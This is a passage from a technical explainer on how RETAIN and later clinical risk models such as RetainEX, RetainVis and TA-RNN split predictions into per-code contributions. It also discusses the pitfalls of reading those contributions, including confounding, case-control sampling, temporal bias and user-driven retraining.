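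Liu, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking Attention-Model Explainability through Faithfulness Violation Test*, measured how often attention weights mislead because they have no sign to show whether a part of the input raises or lowers the model's confidence. For each input, they replaced the word or image region that had the largest attention weight and checked whether the model became less confident in its answer, as a positive weight would suggest. The model instead became more confident for 31% of Yelp reviews, 28% of news articles and 40% of questions about images.

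They then multiplied each weight by its gradient, the rate at which the output changes as the weight increases. The error rates fell to 2%, 3% and 6%. Using only the sign of the gradient gave error rates of 16%, 18% and 27%, so its size matters too. In RETAIN, the gradient of the log-odds with respect to a visit's α is $w^\top(\beta_j \odot v_j)$, if we let each weight vary separately. Multiplying this gradient by α gives exactly the visit's contribution. The lower error rates therefore favor contributions over α, though the percentages may differ for medical records.

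For a patient with one visit, α is always 1. Most of the adults described in *MIMIC-III, a freely accessible critical care database* have only one visit. Contributions are still informative for these patients because β and the embeddings differ between visits.

A patient's α values sum to 1 across all visits, so they get smaller as the record grows. If all visits had equal weight, each would have an α of 0.5 in a record of two visits and about 0.019 in a record of 54, the average in the Sutter data. An α of 0.1 is therefore low in the shorter record and high in the longer one. Contributions shrink too. If the patient in the example had a third visit with the same raw score as the second, and the raw scores and β of the earlier visits did not change, the second visit's α would fall from 0.8 to 0.44 and the contribution of dysrhythmia would fall from 1.60 to 0.89.

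A visit can have a large α and still contribute nothing if its codes' contributions cancel out. Suppose the second visit had a drug with the embedding (−1.0, −0.4) in place of valve disease, and the visit's α and β stayed the same. The drug would contribute −1.60 and dysrhythmia 1.60. The visit would have 80% of the weight but a total contribution of zero, and the patient's risk would be 4.7%. The total would hide these two large contributions, so it helps to look at each code's contribution too.

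### Why β is not a weight on codes

Each entry of β weights one feature of the visit representation rather than a particular code, but many descriptions of RETAIN treat β as a set of weights on codes. RetainVis describes it as the importance of each medical code within a visit, and AlSaad and colleagues call its values "code-level attention weights". *An interpretable risk prediction model for healthcare with pattern attention* also divides RETAIN's attention into a visit level and a code level. *RASPER* (2026), which uses RETAIN to process the coded part of a health record alongside clinical notes, more accurately says that β assigns "featurewise weights to the visit representation".

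In the worked example, dysrhythmia and valve disease have the same β, (0.9, 0.5), because they occur at the same visit. Dysrhythmia contributes almost three times as much, entirely because their embeddings differ. β affects how a visit's contribution is divided among its codes, but only in combination with the embeddings and the output weights.

The sign of an entry in β does not show whether that coordinate raises or lowers the risk, because the signs are arbitrary. RETAIN computes β with a tanh, and reversing the sign of a tanh's input reverses the sign of its output. If we reverse the signs of the numbers in $W_\beta$ and $b_\beta$ that produce one coordinate of β, that coordinate changes sign at every visit of every patient. If we also reverse the sign of the coordinate's output weight, the two changes cancel, and every prediction and contribution stays the same.

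Applying this to the second coordinate of the example changes the output weights from (2, 1) to (2, −1). The first visit's β becomes (0.1, 0.5) and the second visit's becomes (0.9, −0.5). The skin disorder's contribution is still 0.2 × (2 × 0.1 × 0.5 − 1 × 0.5 × 0.4) = −0.02, and the other two contributions don't change. But someone who looked only at β would see a negative second coordinate at the first visit in one version of the model and a positive one in the other.

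Zhao and colleagues describe the same sign change for ordinary networks with a tanh layer, and *Full Rank and Stable Sampling of tanh Networks* (2026) includes the constant terms, which RETAIN also has. Training does not favor either version, because both give the same predictions and the same penalty on large parameters, which depends on the parameters' squares. The random starting values determine which version the model ends up with. Each of the heart failure model's 128 coordinates can change sign separately, so the model has $2^{128}$ versions with different β and identical contributions.

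The effect of an entry in β depends on the embedding and the output weight as well as the entry's size, so size alone can be misleading. At the first visit, the second entry of β is five times as large as the first, but its effect on the skin disorder's contribution is only twice as large.

A reviewer for NIPS (2016), the machine learning conference where Choi and colleagues presented RETAIN, raised a related problem. Multiplying α by a constant and dividing β by the same constant leaves the context vector unchanged, so it may be unclear how much of a visit's weight belongs in each. RETAIN limits the possible values by making α sum to 1 and keeping β between −1 and 1, but different pairs of α and β can still give the same context vector. In the example, α could be 0.15 and 0.85 instead of 0.2 and 0.8. If β were then (0.133, −0.667) for the first visit and (0.847, 0.471) for the second, the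 products of α and β would be the same as before, apart from rounding. The contributions would also be the same, because they depend only on those products.

### Measurements and nonlinear embeddings

The formula for ω also works for inputs other than zeros and ones, such as laboratory results. In that case, $x_{j,k}$ is the measured value, and the contribution is the coefficient multiplied by this value. A large coefficient can therefore give a small contribution if the value is close to zero.

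A code's contribution measures the effect of the code being present, but the contribution of a standardized input measures the effect of differing from the average. De Bois and colleagues predicted blood glucose from earlier glucose readings, insulin doses and carbohydrate intake, all standardized to a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. If the mean glucose reading is 150 mg/dL and the standard deviation is 50, a reading of 100 becomes −1, and a coefficient of 0.3 gives it a contribution of −0.3. A reading of 150 becomes 0 and contributes nothing. If the average carbohydrate intake per five-minute step is 2 grams and the standard deviation is 10, a step without any food becomes −0.2 and does contribute.

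De Bois and colleagues also wanted to know which inputs mattered most over many predictions. Simple averages would be misleading, because positive and negative contributions cancel and predictions with large values count for more. They therefore ignored the signs and divided each contribution by the total for that prediction:

$$\frac{|\omega_{j,k}|}{\sum_{j}\sum_{k} |\omega_{j,k}|}$$

For the patient in the worked example, the shares are 73% for dysrhythmia, 26% for valve disease and 1% for the skin disorder. The shares are easy to average and compare, but they no longer show whether an input raised or lowered the prediction.

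All of these calculations require the visit embedding to be a plain sum. PredictPTB, the preterm birth model of AlSaad and colleagues, instead passes the sum through a nonlinear function, such as a ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. Its published formula for the contributions omits this function. Suppose a visit has only the valve disease code, with the embedding, β and output weights from the worked example. PredictPTB has no α, so the formula gives a contribution of 0.70. But a ReLU changes the embedding from (0.5, −0.4) to (0.5, 0), so the visit actually adds 0.90 to the log-odds. Comparing the sum of the contributions with the log-odds would reveal the discrepancy.

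## How is a contribution chart read, and what does it say about the patient?

A contribution chart arranges a patient's visits along a time axis and plots the contribution of every code at each visit. Codes above zero raise the risk score, and codes below zero lower it. The intercept belongs to no code, so a reader can't calculate the risk score from the plotted values alone. Choi and colleagues published three such charts, all for one patient from the test set of their heart failure study.

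### One patient, three charts

The patient had skin problems for some time, with codes for a skin disorder, a benign growth and the removal of a skin lesion. Later visits had codes for cardiac dysrhythmia, heart valve disease and coronary atherosclerosis (narrowed heart arteries), and the patient was then diagnosed with heart failure. In the first chart, the old skin codes contribute almost nothing and the recent heart codes contribute a lot. The risk score is 24.7%.

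For the second chart, Choi and colleagues fed the same visits to the model in reverse order, so that the heart codes came first and the skin codes last. The heart codes still contributed positively, but less, and the risk score fell to 9.0%. For the third chart, they restored the original order and added two groups of dysrhythmia drugs (antiarrhythmics and anticoagulants) from day 219 onward. Both groups contributed negatively, especially toward the end of the record, and the risk score was 21.7%.

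| Version of the record | Risk score | Log-odds | Odds compared with the first version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original visits | 24.7% | −1.11 | 1 |
| Visits reversed | 9.0% | −2.31 | 0.30 |
| Two groups of heart drugs added | 21.7% | −1.29 | 0.84 |

The intercept is the same in all three versions, so the differences in log-odds come entirely from the contributions. Reversing the visits lowers their total by 1.20, and adding the drugs lowers it by 0.17. Part of that 0.17 comes from valve disease and dysrhythmia at the last visit, whose contributions shrank because the new codes changed α and β.

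This patient, who did develop heart failure, had a score of 24.7%. That is about twice the average rate in the study, where 11.8% of patients were cases.

The reversed record shows that the model responds to the order of visits, unlike logistic regression on counts. Choi and colleagues write that RETAIN can "correctly digest the sequence information", but nobody can check whether the response is correct, because no patient had the reversed history and there is no outcome to compare with the 9.0%. It also isn't obvious that the risk should fall so far. Valve disease and narrowed arteries rarely go away, and the heart codes in the reversed record are at most 18 months old, because the study used only the 18 months before the diagnosis. A more likely reason for the lower score is that patients with serious heart disease keep returning to the doctor and getting more heart codes. Several months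 with only skin visits would then suggest a milder case, or a patient who sees a cardiologist elsewhere.

Choi and colleagues chose this single patient from a test set of roughly 4,900. They don't explain how they chose the patient or report how many other charts looked equally sensible. The example shows how to read the chart, but it is very weak evidence that RETAIN's charts usually make sense.

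### Can a negative contribution show that a drug works?

A negative contribution means that, in the training records, patients with a code and an otherwise similar history received fewer heart failure diagnoses. When the code is for a drug, the drug may be the reason, but so may any other difference between patients who get it and patients who don't. The third chart therefore doesn't support Choi and colleagues' conclusion that "taking proper medications can help the patient in reducing their HF risk".

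A drug can get a negative contribution even if it has no effect. Suppose 1,000 patients have dysrhythmia. The 600 who see a specialist have a 10% risk of heart failure, because the specialist also treats their blood pressure, and the other 400 have a 20% risk. Specialists prescribe the drug far more often than other doctors do, so patients who take it have a lower average risk.

| | Patients with the drug | Of these, heart failure | Patients without the drug | Of these, heart failure |
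|---|---|---|---|---|
| Specialist care | 480 | 48 | 120 | 12 |
| No specialist care | 80 | 16 | 320 | 64 |
| Total | 560 | 64 (11.4%) | 440 | 76 (17.3%) |

If the record has codes for dysrhythmia and the drug but none for specialist care, the model has only the data in the bottom row. Its best prediction is a log-odds of heart failure 0.48 lower for patients on the drug. That prediction is accurate, and the drug's negative contribution correctly describes how the model computes it, but giving the drug to the other 440 patients would not prevent any heart failure.

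Access to care is only one possible explanation for the published chart. Doctors avoid several antiarrhythmics in patients with signs of a weak heart, so a prescription may indicate that the patient's heart still pumps well. It may also indicate which kind of dysrhythmia the patient has, since one code group covers both mild and dangerous forms.

Drugs can also get positive contributions. *RetainVis* reports average contributions for Korean patients who later received a diagnosis of heart failure, and the drug with the largest average per prescription is bisoprolol, at 0.523. Doctors prescribe bisoprolol for high blood pressure and heart disease. Carvedilol, a standard treatment for heart failure, also has a positive average, of 0.157. *RetainVis* sensibly interprets these figures as signs that the patients already had heart trouble, not that the drugs damaged their hearts. A negative contribution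 can likewise reflect the kind of patient who gets the drug, so it doesn't show that the drug protects the heart.

Epidemiologists call one version of this problem protopathic bias. *Medication safety research by observational study design* defines it as bias that occurs when early symptoms of an outcome lead to the exposure. For example, a patient whose ankles swell may get a diuretic weeks before anyone diagnoses heart failure. The diuretic then precedes the diagnosis in the record and helps to predict it, although the failing heart was the reason for the prescription.

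The number of prescriptions also reflects the severity of illness. *Hidden in plain sight* (Rusanov, Weiskopf and colleagues, 2014) compared the records of 10,000 patients who had received anesthesia with the physical status class that anesthesiologists assign. Patients in class 4, who have severe disease, had medication orders on 6.85 times as many days as the healthy patients in class 1, and laboratory results on 5.05 times as many. A model that reads medication codes can therefore learn how sick a patient is from the amount of treatment, whatever the individual drugs do.

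AlSaad and colleagues found that diagnoses and laboratory orders generally predicted preterm birth better than medications and procedures did. They suggest this may be because treatments depend on the doctor's opinion and understanding of the patient, or because treatment codes are less frequent, which gives the model less to learn from.

### Coding habits and unrecorded illness

Even a code that doesn't reflect a treatment partly records what the health system did. In *Biases in electronic health record data*, Agniel, Kohane and Weber (2018) measured this effect for laboratory tests, using data from all 669,452 patients treated at two Boston hospitals in one year. For 233 of 272 common tests, the presence of an order was significantly associated with survival over the next three years, regardless of the result. For 118 of 174 tests, information about the timing of orders, such as the hour,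 day of the week and frequency, predicted survival more accurately than the results did.

This finding matters for contribution charts because, in a record made of codes, the model often sees that a test was ordered but not its result. A blood test gets the same code whether the result is normal or alarming. If that code has a large contribution, the model may have learned that doctors order the test when they are worried. *Routine laboratory trajectories predict organ-level complications in cancer* (2026) describes this pattern in a hospital's cancer records, where doctors often order tests on clinical suspicion and test more frequently as the disease gets worse.

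*RetainVis* has an even plainer example. In its averages per patient, the code "outpatient care - established patient" has the second-largest contribution, 0.286, behind only high blood pressure. This code records that a patient returned to the clinic and contains no information about the heart.

The outcome also depends on what gets recorded. In the study by Choi and colleagues, a patient counted as a case only after at least three visits with heart failure codes within 12 months. A patient with heart failure who rarely saw a doctor would not meet that definition and could have served as a control. The model therefore estimates the chance of repeated heart failure codes, and anything that brings a patient to the clinic more often can raise that chance. AlSaad and colleagues also took their outcome from diagnosis codes, because their data lacked the length of each pregnancy.

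Absent codes contribute zero, so an illness that nobody recorded doesn't appear on the chart. A reader can't tell a healthy patient from one who was never examined. How much these gaps matter depends on which patients they affect. *Bias Associated with Mining Electronic Health Records* (Hripcsak, Knirsch and colleagues, 2011) compared an automated analysis of pneumonia patients with a version that reviewers had checked by hand. The two were similar overall, but errors in a minority of cases substantially changed the calculated death rate.

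Deaths can be missing from health records. *An evaluation of the impact of missing deaths on overall survival analyses* compares a database of lung cancer patients with a more complete source of death dates. Among patients whose deaths the database had missed, 39% had their last recorded activity within a month of dying, and 74% within four months. When a record stops, then, the patient may have died rather than recovered. For patients who received platinum drugs first, the missing deaths made median survival appear about half a month longer. In a simulated version of the database with only 63.4% of the deaths, the error was 3.3 months.

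### How sampling sets the score

The risk score also depends on how many patients without the outcome the researchers included. Choi and colleagues used a case-control design, in which they selected 3,884 patients with the outcome (cases) and a set number without it for comparison (28,903 controls). If they had chosen half as many controls, every patient's risk score would have been higher.

The reason is simple arithmetic. Take all the people in a population with one particular record, and let their odds of heart failure be $o$. Suppose the researchers keep a share $a$ of the people with heart failure and a share $c$ of the people without it. Among those who remain, the odds are

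$$o \times \frac{a}{c}$$

If the choice of controls doesn't depend on their codes, the factor $a/c$ is the same for every record, and the log-odds rise by $\ln(a/c)$ for everyone. This constant belongs in the intercept, so the contributions can stay the same however many controls there are.

To undo the shift, we subtract the log-odds of being a case in the sample and add the log-odds in the population. With $n_1$ cases, $n_0$ controls and a true rate of $\pi$,

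$$s_{corrected} = s - \ln\frac{n_1}{n_0} + \ln\frac{\pi}{1-\pi}$$

Suppose the true rate is 1%. This is an assumption, although the 3,884 cases do make up about 1.5% of the 263,683 patients in the source data. For the published patient, the formula gives −1.11 + 2.01 − 4.60 = −3.70, which is a risk of about 2.4% instead of 24.7%. The risk for the reversed record falls from 9.0% to about 0.7%, and the risk with the two groups of drugs falls from 21.7% to about 2.0%. The contributions in all three charts do not change.

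The same chart, with the same tall marks for dysrhythmia and valve disease, could therefore mean a one-in-four risk at one clinic and a one-in-forty risk at another. The correction also shrinks the difference between the charts with and without the drugs from 3.1 percentage points to 0.4. Comparisons within a chart and the ranking of patients still hold after the correction, but the percentage beside the chart means little without the rate of heart failure in the population.

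The correction is only approximate here because the controls weren't a random sample. Choi and colleagues matched them to the cases by sex, age and location, and required a similar period of observation. Matching by age also affects the score. The model's only inputs were codes, so a 55-year-old and an 80-year-old with identical codes get the same risk score, although heart failure is much more common at 80.

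*A plea to stop using the case‐control design in retrospective database studies* explains that case-control studies became popular because data on each person were costly and researchers couldn't afford to follow large groups. A health system that already has everyone's records doesn't face that cost, although a smaller sample still saves computing time.

The choice of dates causes a problem that changing the intercept cannot fix. Yuan, Beaulieu-Jones and colleagues (2021), in *Temporal bias in case-control design*, point out that many studies collect each case's data from a period that ends at the diagnosis, or a fixed time before it. A doctor seeing a patient has no such date to count back from. These studies therefore oversample the period just before diagnosis and give too much weight to what happens then. Yuan and colleagues cite as an example a 2017 heart failure study by four of RETAIN's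 developers.

Yuan and colleagues demonstrated the effect with childbirth, an event whose timing everyone understands. From insurance claims for 2015, they took 30,000 women who gave birth and 30,000 who didn't. They trained some of their models on one month of records, from three months before the birth or before a matching date for the controls. By then the women's records showed they were pregnant, and the models did well on new patients with the same kind of window. The models did much worse when given every woman's records from January and asked to predict who would give birth during the year. With high confidence, they classified women who would give birth in October, November or December as controls, since most of these women had no pregnancy codes yet in January. The recurrent network had beaten logistic regression on the artificial task but did worse than it on the realistic one.

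Yuan and colleagues acknowledge that pregnancy is an extreme case because the record changes so abruptly. Heart failure develops more gradually, but the published RETAIN chart still has the pattern they warn about. Its tall marks belong to heart codes from the last visits before the diagnosis, when doctors may already have been investigating the symptoms that led to it. The contributions may therefore reflect a diagnosis that was already close. A dysrhythmia code should have a smaller contribution in a patient who receives it for the first time today and who may be years from heart failure or never develop it.

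The length of the window can matter as much as its position. Yuan and colleagues used data from almost 100,000 nurses to simulate studies of olive oil and heart attacks. Olive oil seemed to protect people when they looked back one year from the heart attack, but only 41% of the simulated studies found a significant effect when they looked back two years. RETAIN's 18-month window is a similar choice, and a different window could have changed the contributions.

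### Exploring charts with RetainVis

RetainVis is an interactive program that lets a user examine whether a pattern is typical and what happens if the record changes, neither of which a single chart can show. It runs on RetainEX, a modified RETAIN that also takes the time between visits as input. The *RetainVis* team trained RetainEX on six months of visits from a national sample of Korean insurance records.

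The program opens with a scatter plot in which each point is a patient. Patients with similar total contributions from each code are close together. The user can select a cluster by drawing a line around it, or filter patients by age, sex and risk score. The distances are only approximate because the program reduces the totals to two dimensions, and *RetainVis* warns that a cluster on the screen can mislead.

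For a selected group of patients, the program lists the codes with the largest average contributions and plots how the contributions of nine codes change over time. It lines up all the records at their last visit, so the right-hand edge shows everyone's most recent events. A band around each average shows how much patients differ. The band often narrows to a line on the left because few patients have records that long, so the narrowing is not evidence that patients are alike.

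Patients appear in a list, one row each, with a small rectangle for every visit. The rectangle is red if the visit's total contribution is positive, blue if it is negative and white if it is near zero. Clicking on a patient opens the full timeline, with a separate symbol for each code. Above the timeline, a line shows the risk score the model would have given after each visit, using only the visits up to then. Moving the pointer back along the timeline recalculates the contributions as of that date.

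The last part is an editor in which the user can add or remove codes, move a visit to another date and watch the risk score and contributions change. The edits show how the model responds, such as whether its score would fall if a diagnosis were missing. A doctor can't use them to predict what would happen to the patient, for the same reasons that apply to the heart drugs in the published RETAIN chart. Deleting a prescription creates a record that resembles those of patients who never needed the drug.

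The editor also lets users ask for a larger contribution from a chosen code. The program then retrains part of the model until the contribution rises. This retraining adjusts embeddings that the model uses for all patients.

The abstract of *RetainVis* mentions records of patients with heart failure and cataract, but the case study covers only heart failure, while cataract appears in the comparison of accuracy. The case study follows "Jane", a fictitious data analyst with medical expertise, through an analysis that the team, not an outside doctor, carried out.

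Jane starts with 3,724 patients who received a heart failure diagnosis and selects a cluster of 564 with an average risk score of 0.97. Their top diagnoses are ischemic heart disease, high blood pressure and disease of the brain's blood vessels, all with well-known links to heart failure. She then splits the cluster into three groups. High blood pressure and bisoprolol dominate the first. Patients in the third are older, averaging about 75, with high contributions from high blood pressure, diseases of the esophagus and a bilirubin blood test.

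In the second group, of 230 patients, a prominent code comes from Sasang medicine, a Korean tradition that sorts people into four constitutional types. Jane notes that researchers have studied links between these types and heart disease, and saves the idea for later. More simply, the code may identify people who visit traditional clinics, who may differ from other patients in age, income or where they live. The chart can't distinguish between these explanations.

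Jane also examines a patient who has heart failure but received a risk score of only 0.076. The record contains high blood pressure and other codes typical of heart failure, but also injuries to the head, leg and body in May, followed by pain medication. She suspects that the injuries caused the low score. She removes them and the related drugs, moves the June visits closer together, asks for larger contributions from four heart-related codes and retrains the model. The risk score rises to 0.600.

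This doesn't show that the injuries were the cause. Jane made several changes at once, and in one of them she had the program raise the contributions of heart-related codes, which raises the score almost by definition. To test her idea, she would have had to remove only the injuries and leave the model unchanged.

The closest the study comes to user feedback is the opinions of two medical experts, which were mixed. One wanted something like a conversation partner, with as simple a display as possible. He pointed out that each contribution is one more thing for a doctor to check, so the charts could slow down a decision instead of helping with it. The other found the displays partly unintuitive and hard to interpret at first sight. Both would have preferred a tool that highlights a few points worth discussing and shows the reasons for them only on request.

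The *RetainVis* team had expected more information to lead to more precise diagnoses. After these comments, they concluded that the full program suits researchers who want to explore data, and that clinicians need a simpler version that shows only significant or unusual events. They also say nobody has tested whether the program's features help users solve problems.

### Do the top codes agree with medical knowledge?

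The most common way to check contributions is to list the largest ones and ask whether they make medical sense. *RetainVis* did this with averages over all patients who developed heart failure. It ranked the codes once by average contribution per patient, which favors common codes, and once by average contribution per occurrence, which favors codes that contribute strongly whenever they appear. The table shows the top three of each type.

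| Ranking | Diagnoses | Tests and care | Drugs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Per patient | High blood pressure (0.532), diseases of the esophagus and stomach (0.218), ischemic heart disease (0.200) | Outpatient care, established patient (0.286), glucose (0.097), hematocrit (0.094) | Bisoprolol (0.156), aspirin (0.081), atorvastatin (0.059) |
| Per occurrence | Obesity (0.206), other infectious diseases (0.169), ischemic heart disease (0.156) | Clotting time (0.299), 24-hour blood pressure (0.278), CA 19-9 (0.253) | Bisoprolol (0.523), isosorbide mononitrate (0.243), amlodipine (0.210) |

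The first ranking orders codes by contribution per patient, and the second by contribution per occurrence. High blood pressure leads the first at 0.532, but each occurrence contributes only 0.134, so it must appear about four times in the average record. Bisoprolol is much rarer, at about 0.3 prescriptions per patient, but each prescription contributes nearly four times as much as one occurrence of high blood pressure.

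*RetainVis* concludes that the model can identify factors strongly linked to heart failure, and cites studies on high blood pressure, ischemic heart disease, obesity and thyroid disorders in support. Much of the list fits, but the discussion omits "other infectious diseases" and CA 19-9, a blood marker used mainly for pancreatic cancer, although both rank higher than some of the codes it covers. It supports the broad group "metabolic disorders" with the example of hemochromatosis, an iron-storage disorder that very few patients in such a group have. Almost any list would pass a check that counts the codes that fit and skips those that don't. The averages also leave out the controls, so they can't show whether the same codes contribute as much in people who stayed well.

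AlSaad and colleagues checked PredictPTB on individual patients. For one patient, the largest contribution came from a visit about two years before the delivery. The codes from that visit showed an earlier preterm birth at 30 to 34 weeks because of severe preeclampsia, a dangerous rise in blood pressure during pregnancy. Both are established risk factors for another preterm birth. For a second patient, the model picked out a rare complication of twin pregnancies, and for a third, a urinary tract infection and diabetes.

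AlSaad and colleagues also compared PredictPTB with RETAIN on a single patient. PredictPTB emphasized visits shortly before the prediction, with codes for anxiety, a sore throat and a respiratory infection. RETAIN emphasized visits up to three years before the delivery, with codes for a positive pregnancy test, contraception and a vaginal infection. They judged PredictPTB's explanation more clinically relevant, citing studies that link anxiety and respiratory infections to preterm birth, and suggested that PredictPTB may explain its predictions more precisely.

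That conclusion confuses whether a chart looks sensible with whether it accurately describes the model. RETAIN may have relied on old and irrelevant visits, and its chart may show this accurately. In that case the fault lies with the prediction, and a more sensible-looking chart would have hidden it. Deciding which chart is more faithful requires changing the record and measuring how the prediction responds. The comparison also rests on one patient, whom AlSaad and colleagues selected themselves, and no panel of clinicians judged the charts without knowing which model had produced them.

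Agreement with medical knowledge is more modestly useful for spotting errors in the data. If the top codes for heart failure were all administrative, or if a code that doctors enter only after the diagnosis ranked first, the developers would know that something had gone wrong. A sensible list rules out some of these errors, but it does little to confirm the method behind the chart. Patients who are about to develop heart failure have many heart codes, so a method that picked out the most common ones would look plausible too. In their survey *Explainable AI for clinical and remote health applications*, Di Martino and Delmastro (2022) similarly regard a match with medical evidence as an important step toward credibility, but not as a formal measure of an explanation's quality.

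Two methods can both produce medically sensible explanations and still disagree. *Early Sepsis Detection Using Heterogeneous Structured ICU Data with Explainable Deep Learning* (2026) compares attention weights with SHAP, a method that divides a prediction among its inputs by averaging each input's effect over many combinations of the others. SHAP ranked well-known signs of sepsis highest, including blood pressure and lactate. Attention sometimes gave more weight to vital signs that the hospital measured very often. A doctor could defend either list, so medical plausibility doesn't show which list better describes the model.

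Asking clinicians is better than having developers search the literature, but such studies are small. In *Clinical and Behavioral Determinants of Type 2 Diabetes Remission After Bariatric Surgery* (2026), five clinicians from one institution rated SHAP explanations on seven questions, with average scores between 3.60 and 4.60. They generally found the explanations understandable and potentially helpful for planning care. The paper warns against treating this as evidence of clinical benefit, and the ratings concern SHAP, not attention.

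*From chronic kidney disease classification to genuine early prediction* (2026) reviews 169 studies of AI for kidney disease and finds that only 16 report any method of explanation, mostly without clinical validation. Yang and Liu (2026), in *Application of explainable artificial intelligence integrating with electronic health record in oncology*, note that assessments typically check only whether explanations look plausible. They propose giving a panel of cancer specialists the same cases with and without explanations, randomly assigned, and recording whether the treatment recommendations change. A trial like this would measure whether seeing a contribution chart changes doctors' decisions, and following the patients would show whether the changes are improvements.

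## What did later models change?

RETAIN's log-odds split exactly into contributions from individual codes because the model only multiplies and adds once it has α and β. Developers can therefore change the way the model produces α and β in any way without losing the split. Most of the later models, however, lose it because they put a nonlinear step between the embeddings and the log-odds, which makes the effect of one code depend on what the other codes add up to.

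### Weights that depend on the whole record

RetainEX, the model inside the RetainVis program, changes only the parts that produce the weights. It has two embedding matrices where RETAIN has one, so every visit gets two embeddings:

$$v^a_t = W^a x_t, \qquad v^b_t = W^b x_t$$

Two recurrent networks read the $v^a$ embeddings, and each runs both forward and backward through the visits. Joining the forward and backward states at visit $t$ gives $g_t$ in one network and $h_t$ in the other. The weights are

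$$e_t = w_\alpha^\top g_t, \qquad \alpha_t = \frac{e^{e_t}}{\sum_k e^{e_k}}, \qquad \beta_t = W_\beta h_t$$

These weights then multiply the $v^b$ embeddings. If $u^b_c$ is the column of $W^b$ for code $c$, the code's contribution at visit $t$ is

$$\omega_{t,c} = \alpha_t\, w^\top(\beta_t \odot u^b_c)$$

*RetainVis* uses RETAIN's formula with a different embedding, so the prediction can still be split exactly into contributions from individual codes. But its formula for β has no tanh, so the entries of β can fall outside the range −1 to 1, and a single code can move the log-odds further than the same embedding would allow in RETAIN.

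RetainEX runs in both directions, so a visit's weights can depend on earlier visits as well as later ones. For example, the weights on a diabetes code can depend on whether it is the patient's first or tenth. When an old kidney diagnosis makes a recent drug dangerous, RETAIN assigns the extra risk mostly to the kidney diagnosis. RetainEX can assign it to either code or divide it between them, and the architecture doesn't determine which. The drawback is that every weight now depends on every visit, so deleting even the oldest visit can change all the raw scores and β vectors.

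RETAIN uses one embedding of each code to compute both the attention weights and the code's own contribution to the prediction. A code whose embedding is close to zero therefore contributes almost nothing and has almost no effect on the weights of other codes. RetainEX uses separate embeddings, $u^a$ for the weights and $u^b$ for the contributions, so a code can have a large $u^a$ and a $u^b$ close to zero. Such a code would be invisible on every contribution chart but would still change the contributions of the codes around it.

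### Raising or lowering a contribution on request

The *RetainVis* team introduced the extra embedding so that users could correct the model. Suppose a doctor thinks that a code's contribution is too small. In RETAIN, changing the code's embedding would also change the input to the recurrent networks, and with it the weights at this visit and others. RetainEX leaves $W^a$ alone and retrains only $W^b$, so α and β stay where they were. The retraining minimizes

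$$\mathcal{L} = e^{-s_{pos} + s_{neg}}$$

where $s_{pos}$ is the sum of the contributions that the user wants to raise and $s_{neg}$ is the sum of those the user wants to lower.

The effect is easy to work out for a single contribution that the user wants to raise. With learning rate $\eta$, one step of gradient descent changes the code's embedding to

$$u^b_c + \eta\,\mathcal{L}\,\alpha_t\,(w \odot \beta_t)$$

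and the contribution rises by $\eta\,\mathcal{L}\,\alpha_t^2\,\lVert w \odot \beta_t\rVert^2$, which can't be negative. Take valve disease in the earlier worked example, with a contribution of 0.56, an α of 0.8 and $w \odot \beta = (1.8, 0.5)$. At the team's learning rate of 0.01, the first step adds about 0.013. After 20 steps the contribution is about 0.79, and the patient's risk has gone from 29.7% to about 35%. The contributions of dysrhythmia and the skin disorder don't change at all. Because the rise depends on the square of α, a code at a visit with a small α responds much more slowly.

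*RetainVis* recommends 10 to 20 retraining steps. Retraining took 0.015 seconds on average for a patient with 20 visits and five edited codes, and 20 steps updated the model within a second. *RetainVis* uses an exponential because $-s_{pos} + s_{neg}$ was often above 2 when users wanted to reduce contributions. A sigmoid or tanh is nearly flat in that range, so training would barely change the model.

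The exponential has no minimum, though. It keeps falling as the chosen contribution grows, so the number of steps decides where the contribution ends up. The formula also contains no patient outcomes, and lowering the loss therefore gives no assurance that the predictions have improved. Nor can the user correct one occurrence of a code in isolation. At another visit with weights α′ and β′, the same step changes the code's contribution by

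$$\eta\,\mathcal{L}\,\alpha_t\,\alpha'\,(w \odot \beta_t)^\top(w \odot \beta')$$

If the entries of β′ mostly have the opposite signs, this amount is negative. So the same change a doctor makes to raise the contribution of valve disease for one patient could lower it for another.

### The time between visits

RetainEX attaches three numbers to each $v^a$ embedding, all calculated from $\Delta t$, the number of days since the previous visit. For the first visit, it sets $\Delta t$ to 1.

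| Gap | $\Delta t$ | $1/\Delta t$ | $1/\ln(e + \Delta t)$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 1 | 1.00 | 0.76 |
| 7 days | 7 | 0.14 | 0.44 |
| 180 days | 180 | 0.01 | 0.19 |
| 360 days | 360 | 0.00 | 0.17 |

The reciprocal changes a lot between a gap of one day and a gap of a week, but barely changes between six months and a year. The plain number of days changes little between the two short gaps and much more between the two long ones. *RetainVis* describes the logarithmic version as exponentially decaying, although it falls far more slowly than an exponential. All three numbers are inputs only to the networks that produce the weights, as the date is in RETAIN's optional version.

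TA-RNN puts time into the sum itself. It converts the time $e$ since the previous visit into a vector with $d$ entries, using sines and cosines of different speeds:

$$TE(e, i) = \begin{cases}\sin\big(e / E_{max}^{2i/d}\big) & i \text{ even}\\[2pt] \cos\big(e / E_{max}^{2i/d}\big) & i \text{ odd}\end{cases}$$

$E_{max}$ is the longest gap in the data. If that is 100 days and the vector has four entries, the divisors are 1, 10, 100 and 1,000. A gap of zero becomes (0, 1, 0, 1) and a gap of 30 days becomes (−0.99, −0.99, 0.30, 1.00). TA-RNN adds this vector to the visit's data, $z_t = x_t + TE(e_t)$, and then uses $z_t$ both to compute the weights and to form the context vector:

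$$c = \sum_t \alpha_t\, \beta_t \odot z_t$$

In the version that predicts Alzheimer's disease, each of the 19 coordinates is a named measurement, such as the score on a memory test, so β weights actual inputs, unlike in RETAIN. But each weight multiplies the sum of the measurement and a number that depends only on the date. If a patient's score is exactly average, normalization makes it zero, but its coordinate still adds something to the context vector.

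TA-RNN also changes β by passing the tanh values through a softmax, which makes the weights at each visit positive and makes them sum to 1. A weight can therefore no longer reverse the effect of a measurement. Because each tanh value lies between −1 and 1, the largest weight at a visit can be at most $e^2$, or about 7.4, times the smallest, so β can't come close to excluding an irrelevant measurement.

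The output is a small neural network with a ReLU layer, which also receives demographic data:

$$p = \sigma\big(W_1\,\mathrm{ReLU}(W_2[c;\,dem] + b_2) + b_1\big)$$

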